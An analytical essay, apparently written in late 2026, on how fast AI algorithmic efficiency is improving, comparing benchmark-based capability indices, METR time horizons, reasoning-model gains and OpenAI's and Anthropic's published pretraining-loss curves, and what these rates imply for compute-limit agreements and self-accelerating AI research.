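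The real calculation used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program adjusted the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones. The researchers fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1 to set the scale's zero and unit. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version in different units, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150.

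The equation treats ability as one-dimensional by giving each model a single number. This works fairly well, as the predictions account for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

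The researchers also looked for signs that developers had trained models to do well on particular benchmarks. They compared benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a result with benchmarks on which none had. Models were 0.12 units more capable on the publicised benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would not detect heavy training on mathematics in general, because that would raise a developer's scores on both kinds of benchmark.

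None of this shows that a new method saves the same amount of compute on every task. Newer models usually use better methods and more compute, so they do better at nearly everything. Their scores on different tasks would rise together even if the new methods helped far more with mathematics than with images. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a system, ADeLe, that rates models and tasks on 18 dimensions instead of one. Such ratings could show which abilities a new method improves.

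Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that one unit at the bottom of the scale may not represent the same improvement as one unit at the top. The shape of σ determines how many units separate a score of 50% from one of 88%, and other shapes could fit the data about as well. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly suggests that combining scores may be an attempt to extract more information from narrow benchmarks than they contain, and proposes tracking specific milestones instead.

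The objection matters more for claims about the speed of capability growth than for claims about efficiency. A reliable ranking is enough to find two equally capable models and compare their training compute. But some estimates of efficiency also use the slope of capability against compute, and those estimates depend on the units in which capability is measured.

### From 2.7 to 20 times a year

The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses such a slope. It assumes that

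C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is higher for better methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The researchers estimated k from families of models trained with different amounts of compute but the same methods and data. Only three families, all generations of Meta's Llama, had enough results, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the rate is e^(0.297/0.168), or a factor of about 6 a year.

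The paper also tries several other methods:

| Method | Times per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from Llama families, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Slope from Llama families, most efficient models | 9 | 3–40 |
| Slope from all models, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| Slope from all models, most efficient models | 3.5 | 2.6–4.8 |
| Direct comparison of equally capable models | 10 (median) | 2–400 |
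| Regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7–40 |

Much of the uncertainty comes from k. Llama 2's slope implies progress of about 4× a year, and Llama 3.1's implies about 20×. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but could not find a good reason to exclude it.

The estimates that use all models are also sensitive to k. If one ignores release dates, k is 0.22, which is probably too high because some of the apparent benefit of compute comes from better methods in newer models. The regression, which accounts for release dates, implies a k of about 0.12. With that k, the estimates would rise from about 3 times a year to between 6 and 9. The regression's own figure of 20 is higher still because its yearly rise in b is also faster.

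The direct comparison avoids k. The researchers sorted models into overlapping bands of capability and tracked the least compute used by any model in each band. The compute needed fell 2-fold a year in the two highest bands, and 300-fold and 400-fold a year in two lower bands. Each trend depends on a few models, and the researchers considered this method quite unreliable.

All six central estimates show progress faster than Moore's law, so the finding of rapid progress does not depend on one test. But combining the tests has not made the estimated rate more precise. The 38 benchmarks are also weighted towards mathematics and reasoning, so the result is an average over the tasks people chose to test.

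### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Aaron Scher's estimate for MIRI also uses direct comparison. Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. For each of several score thresholds, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. At the median threshold, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year between 2023 and 2025. An average that gave more weight to thresholds with more data put the factor at about 60.

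Estimated efficiency gains at individual thresholds ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold per year. Scher does not take the results at face value and estimates that the rate is likely about 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Scher stresses that these are rates of catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that an earlier model had. Frontier progress, the contribution of better methods to what the most capable models can do, is harder to measure because usually nobody has trained a very large model with the older methods.

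The two rates can differ because a developer that follows others can train on text from a leading model and already knows that the goal is achievable. The first developer to reach a new level has neither advantage. Extra compute may also bring diminishing returns at the frontier, in which case a better method could improve results as much as an enormous increase in compute.

Distillation is an obvious possible cause of faster catch-up. Scher deliberately included distilled models because future developers will also be able to use existing models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded them from its main analysis, but including them lowered its estimate only from about 6 times a year to 5. This suggests that distillation explains little of the measured progress, although developers often do not disclose which models they distilled.

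One reader objected that inefficient models had inflated Scher's estimate. Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods. If such a model is the first to reach a threshold, the next model to match it will seem like a huge advance in efficiency. The reader suggested reporting one rate for catching up with such models and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

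When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the average fell from about 60× to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×. The reader accepted that these models were not the main cause of the high rates, but pointed out that removing only two models had changed the average a lot. The median is clearly the safer figure. The compute behind many leading closed models is also unknown. For example, OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher had no good estimate of o1's compute.

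Higher running costs also offset some of the savings in training compute. Scher compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about 11 times less compute to train than Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher. But it is a reasoning model, and it wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the same set of tests. Scher estimates that running the tests cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

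### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures capability by the length of tasks, making its units easier to interpret. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it. METR runs an AI model on the tasks and fits a curve for how its success rate falls as they get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

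GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes and o1's was 39 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that METR's method is closely related to the statistics behind school tests, with human time as the measure of difficulty. The ECI uses similar statistics but estimates difficulty from the models' own scores.

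*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines results from 38 benchmarks into one score that predicts models' time horizons well. A formula fitted to about 60% of the models accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons among the rest, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This is some of the better evidence that gains carry over, since most of the 38 benchmarks are not about software. But it concerns capability, which rises with compute as well as with better algorithms.

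Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separate the contributions of compute and algorithms. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth of efficiency)

with all growth measured in logarithms. To find γ, they looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which the models differ in compute but share nearly the same methods. They estimate that γ is about 0.454, so ten times as much compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

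Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives a combined growth rate of 2.62 for compute and efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency grew at a rate of 1.265, or about 3.5-fold a year. By these figures, better algorithms account for a little under half of the growth in time horizons, and bigger training runs account for the rest.

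That split is very uncertain. The 95% interval for efficiency gains runs from about 2 to 37 times a year, and γ comes from only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks rather than measuring them directly. The other family, Llama 3.1, also gave the suspiciously high rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

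In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because better algorithms come from experiments that need it. Halving the growth of compute would therefore halve the growth of time horizons. When they allowed for the contribution of human researchers, the reduction was about 45%. We therefore can't conclude that almost half of the growth would continue if compute stopped growing.

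### What reasoning training improved

The most direct way to test whether an improvement is general is to measure its effect on many tasks. Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem in steps before answering, is a good candidate for this test. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent model trained this way.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated how much extra compute would have matched the improvement from reasoning models. Using the scores and pretraining compute of earlier GPT models, they calculated that GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1 on the science test GPQA. They found increases of about 10-fold for two mathematics tests and for a comparison of two Claude models, though the Claude estimate ranged from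 1 to 100.

Reasoning models barely improved on some other tasks, including GeoBench and a test of creative fiction. Of all the benchmarks for which Ho and Berg had suitable pairs of models, about 10% showed essentially no improvement. Scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. This is easier for a mathematics problem, which has a definite solution, than for a short story, which people can judge differently. But Ho and Berg found exceptions. Reasoning models did better on a test of understanding physical scenes in pictures, and several of them beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, even though GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing. The ease of checking a task is therefore only a rough guide to how much reasoning training will help.

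The 10-fold figure also mixes two causes. Reasoning models do better partly because of their training and partly because they write much more before answering. For the Claude models, Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain to each. The newer Claude model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Only the part due to training is a gain in training efficiency in the usual sense.

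When gains differ this much between tasks, the gain on a combined score depends on the mix of tests and may not match the gain on any one task. Suppose that a method raises mathematics scores as much as 10 times the compute would, but doesn't raise writing scores, and that extra compute raises both equally. A score with equal numbers of mathematics and writing tests would show a gain equivalent to about 3.2 times the compute. With three mathematics tests for every writing test, the gain would be equivalent to about 5.6 times the compute.

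### Which measures sped up

Reasoning models also seem to have sped up progress. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that time horizons also grew faster in 2024 and 2025, although spending on compute did not grow faster than before. This suggests that better methods contributed more.

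Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well they predicted the later data. The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A separate straight line for reasoning models described the data best, starting higher and rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

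WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's unusual rules may be the reason. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on this kind of setting. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

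WeirdML V2 is the exception even though a program can check its answers too. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, easy checking is not enough for rapid progress on a task, and developers also have to train models on similar tasks.

Alternatively, Lewis suggests that part of the acceleration may come from the measurements. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and their scores are more sensitive to differences between models than those of older tests. METR's test combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and progress appears to speed up at about the point where models move from one set to the other. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark with no such join. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

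Changes in the tests could exaggerate the acceleration, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Ho and Berg found that reasoning models rose well above the earlier trend on a single mathematics benchmark whose questions had not changed, so the improvement on that kind of task is real. Acceleration across AI as a whole is much less certain, because the three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming.

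There is little evidence about open-ended work, partly because it is expensive to grade. Even in programming, automatic tests cover only part of what people want. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that a model which passes 60% of the tests on a software benchmark will produce acceptable code less than 60% of the time, because programmers also follow unwritten rules that no test checks. To measure efficiency by that standard, researchers would need experienced programmers to judge code from old and new models with known training compute.

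## Whether pretraining loss can serve as the one measure

Combined benchmark scores depend on which tests go into them, and developers can train for those tests. Pretraining loss seems to avoid both problems, since it measures how well a model predicts text before anyone trains it for particular tasks. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a measure all developers could share, and published OpenAI's record back to GPT-3.5.

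Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. His proposal rests on a general claim about progress, that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction.

### Prediction as the source of other abilities

In the post for OpenAI, Pachocki describes AI development as two steps. A developer first trains a model to predict a very large and varied body of text, then uses prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to draw out the model's latent abilities. On this view, the first step creates the intelligence, and loss measures how well that step went.

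Pachocki calls the pretrained model a compressor because predicting text and compressing it are equivalent. A program that assigns the next token probability p can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make smaller files. Dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the average bits per token, which fell from 1.43 for GPT-3.5 to 1.10 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table shows the main loss values and the abilities Pachocki links to them. The third column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

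| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Linked ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |

These small differences can reflect large changes in ability because much of any program, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, is easy to predict. A small change in average loss can therefore come from a large change on the few tokens that require understanding.

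Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The links in the table were therefore drawn after the abilities appeared, and there are only a few. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, accepts that lower loss and better mathematics arrived together but doubts that this shows causation, because nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

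Pretraining loss could still be good enough as a measure of general progress if models with lower loss were reliably more capable, even if it didn't predict particular abilities.

### Flat loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's figures fail that test for the years in which reasoning training raised capabilities most. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made the same objection in more detail in his reply of 4 December, by setting OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports these values:

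| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 27 points while loss fell by 0.141, a drop about 70 times as large. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a clearly lower score, so loss doesn't even rank the two in the same order as the score.

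Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had different scores (130, 132.9 and 140.5) despite having the same loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Pachocki can accept all of these numbers. He concedes that loss leaves out advances made after pretraining, and he says GPT-4's skill at step-by-step reasoning motivated OpenAI to build reasoning models. In his view, o1 and o3 drew out an ability already latent in models with a loss of about 0.9.

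The table gives some support to this narrower claim. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which both lack reasoning training, the model with the lower loss scores higher. The same is true between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which both have it. Loss may therefore be a good guide to a pretrained model's quality when later training is similar. Kaplan himself calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

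But the defence makes the original claim hard to test, because one can attribute any ability that appears while loss is flat to something latent in the model. It also leaves out most of what improved between 2023 and 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed.

### What else changes the number

Pachocki's measure keeps the test text fixed, but developers change the training text from one model to the next. If a developer doubles the share of code in its training data, the model will probably predict OpenAI's code better, even if it has not improved at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) does not compare models by loss on a fixed dataset.

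Pachocki notes in a footnote that GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on a different kind of text, so their loss on code is a poor guide to their general abilities. His published record therefore starts with GPT-3.5, though he would prefer to compare the earlier models with modern ones on general text. Changes in training data since then could have had a similar but milder effect. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future pretraining gains to come from work such as deciding how much code to include.

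The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, also affects the number. Suppose that a model's losses on all the tokens in a 1,000-byte file add up to 225. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens, the average loss is 0.90. If another tokenizer cuts it into 225 longer tokens and the model predicts the file as a whole equally well, the average is 1.00. One can remove the difference by dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

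bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

In both cases this comes to about 0.32.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer divides code into fewer tokens, an uncorrected graph would make GPT-4o look worse than it was, and part of the flat stretch would be due to the tokenizer change. That change could not explain why o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o.

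Microsoft avoided the problem of comparing losses across different tokenizers by using OpenAI's. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own pretrained model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code and reported a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said this was in the same range as the loss of the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He called Microsoft's access to the test data a special case and said developers with different tokenizers might have to report bits per byte on other shared datasets.

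Microsoft's result shows that two companies can compare losses directly if they share the test text and the tokenizer, but not that the two models are equally capable in general. A company's code has its own style and libraries, and if OpenAI trains on other parts of its codebase, its models have an advantage on this test that Microsoft's model lacks. Converting to bits per byte would not remove that advantage.

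Kaplan adds that developers can easily change their loss without changing the finished product. According to 机器之心, his examples include a different learning-rate schedule at the end of pretraining and a training objective other than plain next-token prediction. This matters most if loss becomes a legal or voluntary limit, because a developer would then have a reason to make its loss look worse, and customers would not notice. Such choices can also distort a comparison when no one is trying to manipulate the loss, as the learning-rate schedule did for Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers.

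### Falling loss and rising efficiency

Even a perfectly comparable loss would not measure algorithmic progress on its own, because a developer can also lower it by using more compute. In the scaling law L = E + a × (G × C)^(−α), loss depends only on effective compute, G × C, so finding the efficiency gain G requires knowing the training compute C.

Suppose that the floor E is 0.5 and α is 0.1, and that a first model reaches a loss of 0.90 with 10^25 FLOPs. A second model reaches 0.90 with 10^24 FLOPs. Its developer has made training 10 times as efficient, though a graph of loss over time would show no progress. A third model reaches 0.80, but its developer has used the first model's methods with 18 times the compute:

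((0.90 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50))^(1/0.1) ≈ 18

The graph would show a large improvement, and the algorithms would be exactly as good as before.

OpenAI's models probably include examples of both cases. Mowshowitz attributes GPT-4.5's lower loss to its being a larger model. The flat loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 may hide real efficiency gains, if OpenAI used better methods to make its pretrained models cheaper instead of better. OpenAI has not published the training compute for these models, so outsiders can't check. Raschka asked for the same graph with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis.

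The unknown floor makes the conversion harder still. As models approach it, Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. The size of this effect depends heavily on where the floor lies. Keep α at 0.1 and consider the fall from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra:

- With a floor of 0.30, effective compute grew about 16-fold.
- With a floor of 0.65, it grew about 5,000-fold.

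Both floors are below the lowest loss that OpenAI has published, which is 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. The same two losses are therefore compatible with either slow or very fast progress, and how much of that progress came from algorithms is a further question.

### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's graph shows loss falling steeply at the end. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the released models, leaving out the unreleased November model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a breakpoint in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. METR now gives a range of about 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet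 och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

The change of slope greatly affects forecasts. At the new rate, OpenAI's released models would go from 0.761 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. A small test set makes each value less certain, but all the models predicted the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift the whole curve more than it would bend it. A change in the training data is a more plausible cause of a bend. If OpenAI began training its models on much more code like its own in late 2025, their loss on this test would drop suddenly and overstate their improvement on other text. The change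 of tokenizer came too early to explain a break in 2026.

Anthropic's record is a partial check, because it comes from different models and different data. Its loss values are lower than OpenAI's, but Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, later reached 0.237, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.225.

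METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Measured only from its endpoints, the loss fell by 0.020 a year up to April 2026 and by 0.043 a year from then to the unreleased November model, about twice as fast. Even that comparison is biased towards acceleration, because released models usually appear on such a graph some time after they finish training, while the newest internal models appear at once. Anthropic's record therefore supports at most a modest speed-up, and does little to rule out that something particular to OpenAI or its test data caused a large part of the sevenfold change.

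If OpenAI's acceleration is real, effective compute must have sped up even more than loss did. When effective compute grows at a steady rate g, the scaling law implies that

fall in loss per year = α × g × (L − E)

The gap between the loss and its floor, L − E, shrinks as loss falls, so if g stays constant, loss gradually falls more slowly. For loss to fall 7 times as fast once it is lower, g has to rise by a factor of about 8 if the floor is 0, and about 11 if the floor is 0.65.

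The two lines in METR's analysis relate loss only to the date, so the ratio between them doesn't show how much of the change came from compute and how much from algorithms. A hypothetical calculation shows how much that split depends on unpublished numbers. It assumes a loss floor of 0.5 and uses the loss near the middle of each period, 0.91 before the breakpoint and 0.82 after it. It also assumes that OpenAI's training compute has grown fivefold a year since the breakpoint, which is the recent trend for the largest training runs.

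| Exponent α | Growth of effective compute per year, before | Growth per year, after | Efficiency gain per year left over, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7-fold | 130-fold | 26-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.3-fold | 11-fold | 2.3-fold |

Both exponents are plausible, but one implies revolutionary algorithmic progress, while the other implies slower progress than most estimates for language models. If OpenAI had instead scaled up its pretraining runs 11-fold in a year, the exponent in the second row would imply no efficiency gain.

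The figures for the earlier period are well below fivefold, so if the scaling law holds, OpenAI can't have been putting both steadily growing compute and steadily better methods into its pretrained models during those years. It probably used much of the extra compute for reasoning training and some of the better methods to cut costs.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't separate the two causes. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and less to AI systems automating the work, although he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

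Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 FLOPs. Anthropic co-founders Kaplan and Sam McCandlish both said the same on 4 December. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOPs in a single run.

This is the best evidence that falling loss in 2026 reflects rising efficiency, at least at Anthropic, since it rules out very large training runs as the explanation for most of its models. But it gives only an upper limit on training compute, and calculating a gain would require the actual compute for both an older and a newer Claude model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also stresses that Anthropic needs a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If some of that compute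 produces training text for the next model, the FLOPs of the final run understate the compute needed to reach that model's low loss, as they do in distillation.

Measures of capability also don't clearly show the acceleration. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break in early 2026. The METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a possible reason on 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long output, such as a chain of reasoning. Better use of long outputs can raise benchmark scores while barely changing loss. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly at using long outputs for some years and then mainly at prediction in 2026, which would explain why capability rose fairly steadily. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that has had less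 review than its reports.

The histories of OpenAI and Anthropic fit the idea that loss and later training contribute separately to capability. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that capability growth roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024, but not until late 2025 at Anthropic. Nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups come from reasoning training, which Anthropic may have scaled up later. OpenAI's speedup came while its loss was flat, so it would not have shown up on a graph of loss.

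## What evidence would establish a general rate

Neither combined benchmark scores nor pretraining loss has turned out to track progress on every task, so a general rate would have to come from a study designed to find one. What the study should measure depends on how people plan to use the rate. A regulator limiting training compute needs the rate for dangerous capabilities, while a forecaster asking whether AI research could speed itself up needs the rate for AI research tasks.

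### Limits on training compute

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers an international agreement that would ban training runs above a fixed number of FLOPs and move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Better algorithms would weaken the agreement. Dangerous models might come to need less compute than the limit allows, so governments would have to lower it. Developers might also be able to train such models on clusters too small to monitor.

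How soon this happens depends on the rate, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. After three years, a fixed capability would need 1/27 of the original compute at 3 times a year and 1/216,000 at 60. The table below works this out for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOPs today, and includes Epoch AI's best guess of 10 times a year and MIRI's median of 16. The last column shows how long the requirement would take to fall to 10^21 FLOPs, which costs about $2,400 on rented H100 chips.

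| Times per year | FLOPs needed after three years | Years until 10^21 FLOPs is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 4.2 |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 2.8 |

The two ends of Barnett's range measure different things. The lower figure comes from work on text prediction, while the higher is MIRI's average for catch-up progress. Catch-up progress is more relevant to a compute limit, because someone trying to evade the limit could learn from existing models.

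A compute limit also has to work for the dangerous capability whose compute requirement falls fastest. Suppose the compute needed for cyberattacks fell 50-fold while the compute needed for the average task fell 10-fold. If regulators had lowered the limit in line with the average, it would be five times too high for cyberattacks. Regulators therefore need an upper bound on the rate of progress for each of a short list of capabilities, and could manage without a rate for AI as a whole.

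In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put efficiency gains for language models at about 3-fold a year, but say that studies cannot rule out 2-fold to 6-fold. They say that at the upper end of current estimates, the compute needed for a given capability could fall 10-fold to 100-fold by 2030, but over four years that is only a 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold gain a year. A 6-fold yearly gain would reduce the compute needed about 1,300-fold. They also say that regulators will need to consider rules that can adapt to rapid changes in the pace of progress, and the case for such rules is therefore stronger than their example suggests.

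### Whether AI research could speed itself up

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors, so better systems can speed it up. In Tadepalli's model, the acceleration sustains itself only if both the share of research tasks that AI can do and its efficiency on those tasks grow fast enough. Efficiency here means how much research AI gets done per unit of compute.

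The condition for efficiency is that this ratio exceeds 1:

return = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If the return on research effort is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the automated research that the same chips can supply. If it is below 1, each round of progress yields less than the next round requires, and growth slows. Tadepalli estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown at 0.86 a year and efficiency at 0.92. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a return of 1.07. Both growth rates are logarithmic, so 0.92 means a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5, per year.

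The 0.92 is a weighted average of four earlier estimates:

| What the estimate measures | Growth rate | Times per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running models on GPQA-Diamond, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Pretraining compute for language models | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1/6 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1/6 |

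The price estimate gets half the weight because it is the only one about running AI models. In the model, the available compute runs copies of automated researchers, so halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of copies the same chips can run. Reducing the compute needed for training doesn't have this effect. However, the price data cover only 19 months, and they are for answering graduate-level science questions, which is not the same as doing AI research.

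The result depends on these weights. With equal weights, the average falls to 0.79 and the return falls to 0.92, so the model no longer predicts self-sustaining acceleration.

The 0.09 estimate is also questionable. Tadepalli leaves out gains that depend on scale, which makes some sense for a forecast that assumes no new chips. But a new method whose advantage grows with compute can still give a large gain at a fixed budget. Forethought's estimate of a 155-fold gain over eight years at a constant budget implies a growth rate of about 0.63. Using that instead of 0.09 raises the return to about 1.17.

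To see how much such uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew all six of the model's inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Progress sustained itself in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

He then calculated how much of the uncertainty each input causes. Each draw either leads to self-sustaining acceleration or doesn't, and 49% do, so the variance is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of that variance on average, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. The efficiency rate matters so much because its return lies almost exactly at the critical value, while the corresponding return for the share of tasks is 3.45. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency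 progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli's 95% range for the growth rate of efficiency, 0.42 to 2.02, is probably too narrow. It excludes 0.09, one of the four estimates he pooled, because he averaged the widths of the four error ranges without allowing for the disagreement between the estimates. Epoch AI's best guess for training, 10 times a year, corresponds to 2.3 and is also outside the range.

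Tadepalli suggests that a policymaker could rule out self-sustaining acceleration by capping efficiency progress. At his central estimate, the return would have to fall by only about 6%, and no current measurement is precise enough to tell whether a cap had lowered it that much.

### An average depends on its weights

Suppose that three tasks each take one unit of compute, and that new methods make them 50 times, 10 times and 2 times as efficient. The arithmetic mean of the gains is (50 + 10 + 2)/3, or about 21. The geometric mean is the cube root of 50 × 10 × 2, which is 10. But someone who does all three tasks now needs

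1/50 + 1/10 + 1/2 = 0.62 units

instead of 3, so total compute falls only 4.8-fold. The slowest task accounts for 81% of what remains.

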